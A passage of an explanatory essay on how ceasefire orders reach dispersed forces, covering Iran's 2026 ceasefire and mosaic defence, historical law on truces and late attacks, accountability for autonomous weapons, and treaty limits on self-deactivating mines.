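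| Japan, 1945 | Radio, written orders and visits by princes | The emperor's voice, and relatives who vouched for him | 1 day from decision to broadcast, longer overseas | Stragglers, the last of whom came out in 1974 |

The speed of the channel did not determine how well a recall went. The Western Front had the fastest and most reliable channel, but men died there because their commanders kept fighting until the armistice took effect. Lettow-Vorbeck, in East Africa, had the slowest channel and stopped on the day he received the terms.

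In both large recalls of 1945, the victors drafted much of the message to the troops but had the defeated side's own leaders issue it. They also started early. Burrough traces the orders for the German fleet's surrender to a memorandum of July 1944, ten months before they were needed. Bulloch, by contrast, wrote his order to Waddell only after the Confederacy had collapsed.

Telling units what to do next also helped. Their orders gave the submarines routes and ports and gave Lettow-Vorbeck a town to march to. A bare order to stop leaves a crew in hostile waters to work out for itself how to survive, as the captains of U-530 and U-977 did.

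These methods probably only partly explain why the forces obeyed. Germany and Japan had plainly lost, and many of their troops must have been glad of an order that let them stop. The same methods might work less well on an army that thinks it is winning. The submarine captains are a slightly better test, because they all served the same defeated country and received much the same order. Nearly all obeyed it, so the few who fled or scuttled their boats probably did so more because they feared what would happen after surrender than because of how the order was written.

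## Did Iran's dispersed units get the order to cease fire in 2026?

In 1945 the German and Japanese chains of command still mostly worked, so the victors could send stop orders through them. Iran had prepared for a war in which its own chain of command might not survive. On 8 April 2026, about 14 hours after Donald Trump announced a two-week ceasefire, a reporter asked Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, why Iran was still attacking. Hegseth replied that Iran would be wise to "get the carrier pigeon to their troops out in remote locations" (CNN, *Hegseth and Caine Hold War Update; Iran Ceasefire Deal Reached*, 2026).

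Most of Iran's units probably got the order to cease fire, since the attacks had largely stopped within two days. Much of the firing on the first day looks more like retaliation than soldiers acting without knowledge of the order. Some of it may have come from soldiers who had not heard, but there is no public record of which units fired or what they knew.

### Mosaic defence

Under Iran's "mosaic defence" doctrine, local commanders keep fighting on their own if an enemy destroys the central leadership. Gulf News reports that Iran developed the doctrine over two decades, particularly in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite of its two armed forces. The doctrine spreads command posts, weapons and units across a country about four times the size of California. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran had had two decades to study American defeats to its east and west,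 presumably in Afghanistan and Iraq (The National, 2026).

This goes further than the US Army's mission command. Iran dispersed its forces on purpose and expected to lose the headquarters above them, while the American paratroopers in Sicily had to improvise because the wind had scattered them. A commander who has prepared to fight without hearing from the capital can't infer anything from its silence. Iran has not published its instructions to commanders, so it is unclear whether those instructions specified, as Bathurst's letter to Pakenham did, what would end the authority to fire.

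The war began on 28 February with an American and Israeli offensive that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IRGC had reported directly to him, and NDTV concluded that it was now "headless". The next day Al Jazeera asked Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi, about an attack on a port in Oman. He said the attack "was not our choice", according to Iran International's *Iran military units acting independently, Foreign Minister says* (2026). According to The Week's *Has Iran’s elite force split up?* (2026), he also called the units "independent and somehow isolated" and said they were acting on general instructions given in advance.

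Iran's opening attacks suggest that its forces were well organized from the start. They struck targets across all six Gulf states shortly after the offensive began, which units in disarray could hardly have done, and The National reports that the scale of the response surprised many people. But the units could have carried out these attacks without speaking to Tehran if their instructions already told them what to attack. Araghchi may therefore have been right that they were isolated.

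### The halt order of 6 March

Iran first tried to restrain these units a week into the war. On 7 March, President Masoud Pezeshkian announced on television that forces had orders to stop attacking neighbouring countries, and he apologized to them. A council of three standing in for the dead supreme leader had approved the order the day before. Harisi reports in *Iran’s President says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks* that dozens of attacks hit Gulf countries after the decision, including three attempts on a Saudi oilfield on the morning of Pezeshkian's speech.

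One explanation is that, as an analysis in The National (2026) argues, no single official in Tehran can reliably turn attacks on or off under mosaic defence. The analysis adds that Iranian presidents have seldom made military decisions. An IRGC commander might have received the order but doubted that Pezeshkian's council was entitled to give it.

Araghchi gave a different account that evening, saying Trump had "almost immediately killed" Pezeshkian's attempt at de-escalation by claiming that the Iranian president had surrendered. This implies that someone in Iran chose to continue the attacks, which is hard to reconcile with Araghchi's description of isolated units six days earlier. Trump's comment also probably came too late to explain that morning's attempted attacks on the oilfield.

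The order was also easy to read narrowly. It let Iranian forces attack a neighbour if someone attacked Iran from that neighbour's territory. The Gulf states said they would not let anyone attack Iran from their territory, but Iran maintained that it was aiming at American military assets there. A commander who believed that American aircraft were using a Gulf base could keep firing at that country and think he was obeying. This would be the fourth of the five failures, in which a unit believes a stop order but reads it as compatible with its old order.

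### The first day of the ceasefire

By April Iran had a new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba. He communicated mainly through runners carrying notes because Israel was trying to kill him, according to Axios' *How Iran's supreme leader reached a truce with Trump* (2026). All the major Iranian decisions of 6 and 7 April went through Mojtaba Khamenei, while Araghchi pushed IRGC commanders to accept a deal.

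Just Security's *Early Edition* (2026) puts Trump's announcement at 6:32 p.m. on 7 April in Washington, which was 2:02 a.m. on 8 April in Tehran.

| Time in Tehran | Time since announcement | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:02 a.m. | 0 | Trump announces the ceasefire |
| Moments later | Minutes | Israel warns three times of incoming Iranian missiles |
| 2:17 a.m. | 15 minutes | US forces receive the order to stand down |
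| By 2:47 a.m. | 45 minutes | Araghchi says Iran will stop if attacks on Iran stop |
| About 4 a.m. | 2 hours | State broadcaster reads out the supreme leader's order to cease fire |
| From 8:30 a.m. | 6½ hours | Iran launches more than two dozen drones at Kuwait |
| About 1:30 p.m. | 11½ hours | A drone hits a pumping station on a Saudi oil pipeline |
| About 4 p.m. | 14 hours | Hegseth makes his remark about the carrier pigeon |
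| 1:30 a.m., 9 April | 23½ hours | Reports of Iranian fire at Israel and Gulf states continue |

Malay Mail's *Israel issues multiple missile warnings after Iran fires toward territory* (2026) describes the three warnings. Those missiles don't show that a cease-fire order failed, because Iran had not yet issued one and some of the missiles may already have been in the air. Iran International's *Iran’s supreme leader orders all military units to cease fire* (2026), citing CNN, reports that the order came from the state broadcaster, IRIB. Parul's *US Israel Iran Ceasefire Latest Update* (2026) quotes IRIB as warning that "this is not the end of the war" before telling every branch of the military to cease fire.

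Iranian fire stopped for a time, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S., Israel and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire but attacks resume* (2026). Then Iranian state television reported an attack on an oil refinery on Lavan Island, in the Gulf. Shortly afterward, the United Arab Emirates fired at an incoming missile barrage. Kuwait reported 28 drones that day and severe damage to three power and desalination plants. Saudi Arabia shot down nine drones, according to Fox News' *President Trump’s ceasefire with Iran draws praise from world leaders* (2026).

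According to NTD's *What We Know About US–Iran Ceasefire* (2026), Iran was reportedly still firing at 6 p.m. Washington time on 8 April. By the following afternoon the truce seemed to be largely holding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Can the US, Iran Agree to a Durable End to the War?* (2026). Iranian fire therefore outlasted Trump's announcement by at least 23½ hours and probably by less than 44. A more exact figure is impossible, partly because the parties never made clear when the ceasefire was supposed to start.

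### Had the units heard?

American officials said Iran's commanders were hard to reach. At the same briefing, covered in CNN's *Pentagon Gives Update on Iran War After Ceasefire Reached* (2026), Hegseth said Iran's command system was so badly damaged that its forces "can't really talk and coordinate". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more than 2,000 command and control nodes had been destroyed. If they were right, the United States had spent 38 days damaging the network Iran now needed to call off its forces. The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) adds that Iran was under an internet blackout.

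The War Zone also writes that Iran had warned that word would take time to reach its units. This seems to be a mistake, because Iran International's *US confirms ceasefire in force, suspends strikes on Iran* (2026), citing Axios, attributes the warning to the White House. The article appeared at 3:10 a.m. Tehran time, most of an hour before IRIB read out the supreme leader's order, so the White House was predicting a delay rather than reporting one.

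A broadcast can also reach units when the chain of command is broken, because a unit that has lost its headquarters may still have a radio or a television. But it is less good at proving who sent the order. In 1945 the Japanese emperor recorded his announcement himself and still sent princes to vouch for it. In Iran a broadcaster read out a statement from a new leader in hiding, so a careful commander might well have waited for his own superior to confirm it.

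A few of the late drones might have left before the broadcast. Shahed-type drones, the propeller-driven attack drones that Iran uses in large numbers, fly at roughly 180 km/h. To leave before 4 a.m. and reach Kuwait at 8:30, one would have had to cover about 800 km, slightly more than the distance from Tehran, and Iran has launch sites much closer to Kuwait. In any case, Kuwait's count was of drones launched after 8:30.

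The pause in the firing is harder to interpret. Units that had not heard about the ceasefire should have had no reason to pause. But Alma Center's *Daily Report* (2026), from an Israeli research organization, counts 479 waves of Iranian attacks on Israel over the 40 days to 8 April, an average of about one every two hours, so a short lull could have been chance.

### Retaliation, last shots or disobedience?

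Iran said its later attacks on Israel, the UAE, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia were retaliation for American and Israeli attacks, including the one on the refinery, according to Axios' *Iran ceasefire clouded by confusion, contradictions* (2026). It did not blame its communications. An American defence official told Axios that neither the United States nor Israel had hit the refinery.

In May the Wall Street Journal reported that the UAE had attacked Iran's Lavan refinery "around the time" Trump announced the ceasefire, but it gave no exact time. AFP could not verify the attack (*UAE attacked Iran last month, says WSJ*, 2026). The UAE did not deny it and pointed to its right to respond to hostile acts (Ynet, *UAE secretly struck Iran*). The UAE was not among the three countries that had agreed to the ceasefire, but Iran had promised to stop only if attacks on it stopped. An Iranian commander who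 learned that the refinery was burning could reasonably have concluded that this condition had not been met.

Israel may have given Iran another reason. According to Parul, Israel said after the ceasefire announcement that it was still attacking Iran. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Israeli military later said it had not attacked Iran since 7 April. Trump announced the ceasefire at 1:32 a.m. on 8 April, Israeli time, so both statements can be true only if the military was using the American date.

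The governments also disagreed about whether the ceasefire covered Lebanon. Pakistan, which had mediated, said it did, but Israel said it did not and hit more than 100 targets there within ten minutes on 8 April. Iran called the strikes a violation, so even a commander who knew the terms might have been unsure whether he still had to follow them.

Retaliation explains the attack on the UAE better than it explains the other attacks. No one in these reports accuses Kuwait or Saudi Arabia of bombing the refinery, and a Kuwaiti desalination plant is a strange target for revenge on Israel or the United States. Iran might have seen all the Gulf states as part of one American alliance, but it had been attacking them for weeks before anyone hit the refinery.

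Beth Sanner, a former deputy director of national intelligence, told CNN she thought some Iranians did not know about the ceasefire, while others were "getting the last shots off" and trying to prove a point before talks began. Commanders on both sides have an incentive to fire last shots, as they did on the last morning of the First World War. The United States made more than 800 strikes on its final night, but its forces stopped when the ceasefire began. An attack 11½ hours into a ceasefire is late for a last shot and makes more sense as a show of strength before the negotiations.

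Outright disobedience is also possible, since Araghchi would not have had to push the IRGC commanders if they had all wanted a deal. In public the IRGC went along with the ceasefire, saying only that it had its "hand on the trigger" in case of another attack. The best evidence that it obeyed is that Iran did not fire missiles at Israel again until 7 June, after Israel had bombed the southern suburbs of Beirut, according to the Associated Press's *Israel says Iran launched missiles in first bombardment since fragile ceasefire* (2026). A government with many missile units that it could not reach or control would have struggled to keep them quiet for 60 days. This is weaker evidence about the first day, because Iran had time to repair its communications afterward.

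A government can also use its dispersed command as an excuse to disown an attack that benefits it, as Araghchi's remark about Oman allowed him to do in March. In April, though, Iran claimed the attacks, and the excuse was useful to Washington instead. If the late missiles came from soldiers who had not heard about the ceasefire, Trump did not have to treat them as a breach and go back to war. The explanation also suited Hegseth, who was telling reporters how thoroughly he had destroyed Iran's command system, but he may still have been partly right.

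Retaliation under a conditional order seems the most likely main cause, though slow delivery may explain some of the firing in the first few hours. To distinguish the two causes, investigators would need to know which units fired and when each one received the order to cease fire. If slow delivery was the cause, the most isolated units should have been the last to fire, whereas if Tehran ordered the attacks, units in good contact should have stopped and then started again.

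### Aircraft that could turn back

A force that is still in contact is much easier to stop, as Israel had shown a year earlier. On 24 June 2025, the first morning of the ceasefire that ended a 12-day war with Iran, Israel accused Iran of firing missiles after the deadline, which Iran denied. Israeli aircraft were reportedly on their way to bomb Tehran when Trump posted a demand that Israel bring its pilots home. He also telephoned Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. Netanyahu's office said that Israel destroyed a radar site near Tehran but held back from further attacks after the call.

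The Israeli crews had working radios, and their commanders knew where they were. The Jerusalem Post puts the flight times for an Israeli response to Iran in 2026 at three to four hours, which leaves time for a political argument and a change of orders. Israel still bombed the radar site. Its pilots could have received an order to drop nothing, so the limit on this recall was what Netanyahu was willing to order.

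The United States probably recalled at least one bomber in the same way in April 2026. The War Zone reports that a B-52 that had taken off the day before returned to its base in England on the morning of 8 April with weapons still under its wings. Iran was fighting mostly with ballistic missiles and one-way drones, which have no crew to call back, so its ceasefire order had to reach the launch crews before they fired.

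### What became of the ceasefire

After the April ceasefire, the United States and Iran reached a 60-day memorandum of understanding in June, but by 8 July Trump had declared the ceasefire over and the United States was bombing Iran again, according to CNA's *US carries out another round of strikes on Iran* (2026). Axios' *Trump ordered military not to conduct strikes in Iran Friday* (2026) reports that Trump then approved daily strikes for 13 days before ordering a pause on 24 July.

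The memorandum expired on 17 August without a permanent deal, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026). Iran said the agreement had never entered its implementation phase. It said the United States had broken the agreement almost immediately and would have to return to it before talks could resume, according to Reuters' *Iran denies extending ceasefire with US, says agreement never entered implementation phase* (2026). Even an Iranian unit with perfect communications would still have needed its government to tell it whether a ceasefire existed.

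By October the fighting had spread. A Saudi-led coalition had begun a major offensive against the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, and an attack had set Riyadh's main airport on fire. On 10 October Trump was considering joining the offensive, according to Associated Press' *Trump weighs joining the fight against Houthis after Riyadh airport attack* (2026).

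## Who answers for an attack by a unit that had not heard of the ceasefire?

Some of the Iranian crews that attacked Kuwait on 8 April 2026 may not have known there was a ceasefire. If so, the traditional law would excuse the crews but not release Iran from its promise, because a truce binds a government from the agreed time but binds a soldier only once he has notice of it. The notice rule is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon, which has no knowledge for a court to examine. The court has to ask who activated the weapon, what that person knew, and whether anyone kept a way to stop it.

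### When a truce binds the state and when it binds the soldier

In *The Law of Nations* (1758, book III, chapter 16), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote that a truce binds governments as soon as they conclude it. Their subjects are bound only after their own government has notified them, because nobody can obey a law he does not know about. A soldier who attacks before reliable news could have reached him has done nothing punishable. But his government must still keep its promise by returning anything its forces captured after the truce should have begun.

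In Vattel's example, a ship's crew at sea have not yet heard that the governments have published a truce, and they sink an enemy vessel. The crew owe nothing, and neither does their government, since it could not have told them sooner. If they had captured the vessel instead, they would have to return it, so the rule protects property much better than lives.

Vattel made an exception for people whose ignorance of the truce was their own fault. They had to pay for the damage, though they deserved a lighter punishment than someone who broke the truce deliberately. This exception might cover an officer who doubted that the war was still on but let a neutral ship go without asking for news, as Waddell apparently did in June 1865.

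The American jurist James Kent restated the rule in *Of Truces, Passports, and Treaties of Peace*, a lecture in his *Commentaries on American Law*. He added that notice could be "constructive", meaning that the law treats a person as knowing something whether or not he does. Time limits like those in the Treaty of Ghent work this way.

Article 139 of the *Lieber Code of 1863*, the Union army's rules of conduct in the American Civil War, made the same distinction. An armistice bound the two sides from the agreed day, but officers were responsible only from the day "when they receive official information of its existence". Under this wording, Onoda was arguably responsible from late 1945, when an air-dropped leaflet with a printed order in his general's name reached him, even though he decided the order was a forgery. He could have replied that such a leaflet was not official information.

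The Hague Regulations of 1907, annexed to the convention in *War on Land* (1907), turned notice into a duty. Under Article 38, the parties must notify the competent authorities and the troops officially and in good time. Fighting stops immediately after the notification or on a date the parties have fixed. The articles around it cover other questions:

- Article 36 deals with armistices that have no set duration, and Article 37 with general and local ones.
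- Article 39 leaves the parties to settle what contact they will allow with and between civilians in the war zone.
- Article 40 lets one side denounce the armistice if the other seriously violates it, and resume fighting at once in an emergency.
- Article 41 covers violations by private persons acting on their own initiative. The injured side may demand only their punishment and, if necessary, compensation.

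A unit that has not heard of the armistice fits neither Article 40 nor Article 41 well. It is acting on its government's orders rather than its own initiative, but the government did not choose to break the armistice. Vattel would have called the attack an accident that gave the other side no reason to go back to war. Hegseth put Iran's late attacks in much the same category with his remark about the carrier pigeon. For everyone except the victims and the crew, whether the attack counts as an accident probably matters more than whether anyone goes to prison.

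The 1907 convention also goes further than Vattel on compensation. Under its Article 3, a state that violates the Regulations must pay compensation "if the case demands", and it is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do. A government that was slow to notify its troops could therefore owe money even for what it cannot return, such as a sunken ship or a dead sailor.

### Returning the ship without blaming the captain

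Prize courts could often settle a late capture without blaming anyone. Kent describes a case before a British court in Halifax in April 1815. An American privateer had captured a British vessel within the time allowed by the Treaty of Ghent, and a British warship retook it after the limit had passed. Neither captor knew about the peace. The court held that the Americans had possessed the vessel lawfully and that nobody could take it from them by force in peacetime. The British captain lost his claim because of the date, although he had acted in good faith.

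Cases were much harder for the courts when there was no ship to return. In 1783 British warships destroyed an American ship, the *Mentor*, off Delaware Bay. The fighting had officially ended, but neither side's crews knew. The owner first sued the man who had carried out the attack, but the High Court of Admiralty in London refused to award damages.

About ten years later, the owner sued again, this time against the admiral who had commanded the British squadron in the area. Sir William Scott decided the case in 1799. The admiral had been thirty leagues (about 90 nautical miles) away and had known nothing about the attack. Scott could find no case in which a prize court had held a commander responsible at such a distance, and he too rejected the owner's claim.

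Scott thought the owner could claim only from the person who had done the damage. Kent favours the view that an officer who did not know of the peace would still have to pay, but that his government should then reimburse him. This would have been sensible, because the victim would get his money and the cost would fall on the government that had failed to send word in time. But the earlier court had already rejected a claim against the person who had done the damage, and sixteen years after losing his ship the owner had received nothing.

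Kent suggests that the owner should have appealed the first decision if it was wrong. He reconciles the two decisions by supposing that prize courts had wide discretion and followed no fixed rule. Vattel would also have denied the owner compensation. So an attack after the peace could leave a victim with nobody to claim from, even when every ship had a human captain.

Courts also had to decide how much a captor needed to know. In 1801 the French privateer *Bellona* captured a British ship, the *Swineherd*, after the French crew had repeatedly heard of a royal proclamation that the two countries had signed preliminary articles of peace. But no French document confirmed it, and the five months allowed for the Indian seas had not run out. A French court let the privateer keep the ship, and the Council of Prizes in Paris upheld the decision in 1803.

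Kent preferred a stricter rule, under which a captor who knows about the peace cannot keep what he takes, even within the time limit. He borrowed Emerigon's reasoning that if a capture is void because the law presumes the captor knew, it should certainly be void when he really did. Emerigon was a French jurist. It is hard to decide which reports of peace should count. The French council demanded a French document, which let a crew that wanted one more prize ignore good evidence.

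### An officer who said he had not heard

Ignorance can also be a defence to a criminal charge. In February 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Gerhard Grumpelt, a German engineer lieutenant who trained U-boat officers. According to *The Scuttled U-Boats Case*, he sank two submarines at Cuxhaven on the night of 6–7 May 1945. Germany had surrendered them two days earlier, along with its other ships in the area. The prosecutor argued that breaking the terms of a surrender or armistice was a war crime.

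Grumpelt admitted sinking the boats but said nobody had told him the terms of the surrender. He had heard the codeword *Regenbogen*, the order to scuttle, and claimed he never learned that the navy had cancelled it. He also relied on a standing order that if a leader failed to do his duty, the next in line had to do it for him. A defence witness said this order applied even to ordinary seamen. An order like that is unusually hard to recall, because telling the captains to stop does not release the men below them from it.

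Other evidence contradicted Grumpelt's claim that he heard about the armistice only on 7 May. Werner Klug, the captain of one of the submarines, testified that he met Grumpelt on 5 May, after the cancellation had arrived. The two men decided it did not bind them because it came from a local security division with no authority over U-boats. Grumpelt's own machinist said people generally knew that an armistice had been signed and that operations had ended on 5 May.

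The court sentenced Grumpelt to seven years in prison, which a higher military authority reduced to five. The simplest explanation is that the court did not believe him. It could also have held that an officer who knows the fighting is over must find out the terms before he destroys anything. If Klug was telling the truth, Grumpelt had received a stop order and rejected it because of who sent it. That would make his defence weaker than plain ignorance, although he and Klug may have been right about the chain of command.

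The traditional rule depends mainly on what the soldier knew:

| What the soldier knew | What he faces | What his government owes |
|---|---|---|
| He had not heard and could not have | No punishment; Vattel would not make him pay, but Scott thought the victim could claim from him | Return of captures, and reimbursement if he has to pay |
| He had not heard, through his own fault | He pays for the damage; light punishment or none | Return of captures |
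| He had heard | He pays and faces severe punishment | Return of captures, and punishment of the offender; by refusing, it violates the truce itself |

The government has to give notice in all three cases. Kent describes this as a duty of due diligence, so a government that makes a serious effort and fails is better placed than one that does not try.

### What changes when the unit is a machine

A court cannot excuse or punish an autonomous weapon for attacking after a ceasefire, whether or not the weapon had received the order to stop. The ICRC holds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and that they remain accountable for that judgement and cannot hand it to a machine.

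Scott refused to hold the admiral liable for the *Mentor* because someone nearer had carried out the attack. With an autonomous weapon, nobody is nearer to the attack than the person who activated it, so the victim has to seek redress from that person. He may also be far away and know nothing about the particular attack, but unlike the admiral, he made a decision that led directly to it.

A soldier acts on what he knows when he fires, whereas the operator of an autonomous weapon commits himself in advance and may do so days before it attacks. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explain that the operator relies on assumptions about what the situation will be when the weapon attacks. They ask how far in advance people may make the judgements the law requires,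 and find that states have not settled this.

Suppose an operator activates a weapon at 6 p.m. on Monday to hunt enemy radars for 72 hours. On Tuesday evening the two governments agree to stop fighting at noon on Wednesday. The weapon destroys a radar at 6 p.m. on Wednesday, six hours into the ceasefire. If a court considers only what the operator knew on Monday, he has a complete excuse. But by the time the weapon attacked, he may have known about the ceasefire for nearly a day.

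A court would therefore also need to ask what he could still do on Tuesday evening. If he had a working link and did not use it, he is much like a soldier who hears of a truce and fires anyway. If enemy jamming had cut the link, he knew about the ceasefire but could do nothing. The old rule offers little guidance in that case, because a soldier who knows about a ceasefire can normally at least hold his own fire.

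The court could then ask why, on Monday, the operator had chosen that weapon and a 72-hour period. If the enemy had seemed ready to fight for months, the choice might have been reasonable. If newspapers were reporting that a deal was close, he had good reason to set a shorter period or use a weapon he could recall. Launching the chosen weapon anyway would resemble the fault that Vattel described, because the operator had left himself unable to act on news of a truce.

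The ICRC supports part of this argument. It holds that commanders and other users must ensure that every possible attack will be lawful, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. They must allow for reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and attack. They can do this only if they set strict limits on the weapon and where it operates.

It is less clear whether the ICRC counts a ceasefire among these changes. Its paper concerns the rules on whom and what a force may attack. A surrender matters under those rules because a soldier who has surrendered is no longer a lawful target. But an enemy radar usually remains a military target during a ceasefire. A weapon that destroyed the radar would break the ceasefire and could restart the war, even if it followed all the rules that protect civilians and prisoners.

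### Is the existing law enough?

The state's responsibility is easier to establish, because launching a weapon is an act by a member of its armed forces, and Article 3 of the 1907 convention covers all such acts. The state might use Vattel's excuse that it could not have sent word sooner, but one could object that it chose a weapon it could not recall. This objection is stronger now than in 1815, when governments sent out ships they could not reach for months and this was not considered wrong in itself. Navies had no radio then, but a state can now often choose a weapon with a working link or a short time limit.

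Victims would still have to show whose weapon it was. Boulanin and colleagues argue that complying with the law requires the ability to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to the humans responsible. Without this, nobody can establish whether a state or an individual is responsible. The problem also arises with human forces, since there is still no public record of which Iranian units fired on 8 April.

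Individual responsibility is harder to establish. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. An autonomous weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine applies only if a human subordinate has committed one. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to charge the operator or commander for his own decision and prove what he knew or intended. Someone who launched a weapon in good faith two days before an unexpected ceasefire would probably be innocent, as an uninformed soldier would be.

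Several people may also share the decision to use the weapon. One might program the target types, another choose the area, a third set the duration and a fourth launch it. Perhaps only the third knew that peace talks were under way. Boulanin and colleagues find it unclear whether responsibility lies with one person or several and, if several, how their contributions combine.

They trace part of the wider dispute to two readings of international humanitarian law. On the first reading, the law regulates only effects, so armed forces may use any mix of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. On the second, people must also make certain judgements themselves. Someone who holds the first view can more easily accept the existing law, because it already forbids unlawful results. On the second view, a weapon might be unlawful even if it hit only military targets,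 because nobody made the required judgement close enough to the attack.

States agreed in 2019 that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. But Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the law provides no general answer on how much human involvement it requires. They do not choose between the two readings, but recommend that states spell out what users must know and do, and how to trace the consequences to a person or a state.

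The ICRC wants a new binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The treaty would restrict all others, including by limiting how long they operate and requiring that people can intervene and deactivate them in time. The ICRC's main reasons are that these weapons endanger people and make it difficult to comply with existing rules. It recognizes that they also make accountability harder, but leaves that question to other work, including a 2022 SIPRI report.

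The ICRC derives strict limits from rules already in force, and the preamble in *War on Land* keeps people under the protection of "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" in cases the Regulations do not cover. But two careful officers applying these general principles could easily disagree about whether 72 hours is too long, and a treaty could settle the question by setting a time limit.

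For late attacks, existing law seems adequate for making a state pay, provided someone can identify the weapon. It gives operators much less guidance in advance about what they must do. The most useful addition would be a rule making it a fault in itself to give up the means to stop a weapon when a ceasefire is foreseeable and a safer choice is available. A court could then judge the decision to launch without proof that the operator wanted the weapon to attack after the fighting was supposed to end.

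## Which weapons are already required to stop by themselves?

A rule against giving up the means to stop a weapon would have precedents. Since 1907, governments have required some weapons, beginning with sea mines, to become harmless without any message from their owners. An ordinary mine has no receiver, so nobody can recall it, and it will explode when triggered for as long as its parts work, even years after the war has ended.

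The most precise rules cover anti-personnel mines and set limits in days and percentages. Governments have discussed limits on time and area for autonomous weapons but have not agreed on any figures. Neither the mine rules nor the limits discussed for autonomous weapons require a weapon to stop when a ceasefire begins.

### Mines and torpedoes at sea

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 covers automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. According to its preamble, it was impossible at the time to forbid these mines, so the convention restricts them instead. Article 1 sets three conditions:

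- A drifting mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- A moored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

The rule on drifting mines is an early solution to the problem of lost link. A mine must become harmless within an hour of the crew losing control of it, without having to receive a message. That is long enough for a fleeing ship to leave mines in the path of its pursuers, but it limits how far the mines can drift towards other ships.

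Article 3 set no fixed deadline for making a moored mine harmless while it stayed on its cable. Countries at war only had to do their utmost to make such mines harmless "within a limited time". Once they stopped watching the mines, they had to warn shipowners as soon as military needs allowed. A well-made mine on a sound cable could therefore stay dangerous for the whole war and long afterward.

The torpedo rule would have covered the eight torpedoes that the German submarine U-530 fired and missed with in May 1945, but the convention did not strictly apply to that war. Article 7 made it binding only if every country in the war had joined. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, a study of how states have behaved since, the convention has never strictly applied in any war. The convention also leaves out modern influence mines,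 which can react to a ship's magnetism or sound. The study concludes that the convention has still influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice rather than a treaty.

### How a land mine stops itself

The main limits on how long land mines stay active are in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons governments consider excessively harmful or indiscriminate. The amended text, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), applies to civil wars as well as wars between states. It defines three ways for a mine to stop itself:

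| Method | How it works | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | An automatic mechanism destroys the mine | Fragments |
| Self-neutralization | An automatic mechanism makes the mine inoperable | An intact mine that should not explode |
| Self-deactivation | An essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good | An intact mine that should not explode |

Self-destruction and self-neutralization both depend on a mechanism working at the right time, so if the timer jams, the mine stays live. A self-deactivating mine needs battery power to explode, so it stops working when the battery runs out, just as authority with a time limit lapses without anyone having to revoke it.

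Self-destruction gets rid of the mine, whereas a deactivated mine still looks dangerous. Some mines also have an anti-handling device, which sets the mine off when someone tampers with it. If that device still works after the mine deactivates, the mine could be safe to step on but kill the person who comes to remove it. The protocol therefore forbids anti-handling devices that can keep working after a self-deactivating mine has deactivated.

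### The limits applied to 10,000 mines

The protocol's technical annex sets two limits for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which armies scatter by artillery, rocket or aircraft. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

For 10,000 activated mines, this means:

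10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000 mines that have not self-destructed after 30 days

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 mines that still work after 120 days

If 1,000 mines are left on day 30 and none of them self-destructs later, the back-up has to disable 990 of them, or 99%. If the self-destruct mechanisms work better and leave 100, the back-up has to disable only 90% of them.

The 990 disabled mines would still be on the ground with their explosive inside. A clearance team could not safely assume that any particular mine was disabled, so it would have to treat all 1,000 as live. Both limits also apply only to activated mines. They exclude mines that never armed themselves, even though someone still has to remove them.

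Suppose a ceasefire begins ten days after an army scatters the 10,000 mines. Under the limits, all of them could keep working for another 20 days. After that, 1,000 could keep working until day 120, which is 110 days into the ceasefire, and ten could keep working indefinitely.

The other 9,000 could also cause trouble when they self-destruct. A soldier who hears explosions across the line two weeks into a ceasefire may well think someone has broken it. The annex requires armies to record how many mines they scattered, when they did so and when the mines should self-destruct, so they could at least warn the other side.

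### Do the devices work in the field?

The annex requires armies to have mines designed and built to meet the limits, which does not guarantee that the mines will meet them in use. The 30-day limit is fairly easy to test. If *n* mines all self-destruct on time, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than *p* when:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This takes 29 mines without a single failure for a failure rate of 10%, and 2,995 for a rate of one in 1,000. Each test has to last 120 days unless the tester can age the battery faster. The result holds only for mines stored, delivered and left in similar conditions.

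Self-destruct devices can fail much more often in war than in tests. The M85 is an Israeli submunition, a small bomb that a shell or rocket scatters in large numbers. Each one has a device meant to destroy it if it does not explode on landing. Tests had suggested that around 1% would be left unexploded. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, an analysis published by Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and unexploded bombs, put the figure at about 10%.

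A 10% failure rate would just meet the annex's 30-day limit for mines, but it would be 100 times the 120-day limit unless a back-up disabled nearly all the mines that failed to self-destruct. The comparison is imperfect, because the M85 is meant to explode on impact and self-destructs only if that fails, whereas a mine has to lie undisturbed for weeks and then destroy itself. But both depend on a small, cheap device working after a violent delivery.

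The protocol does little to reveal such differences. Governments must report every year on the steps they take to meet the technical requirements, but not on how many mines fail in the field. They could often work out that number, because the annex requires them to record how many mines they scattered, and clearance teams can count how many they find.

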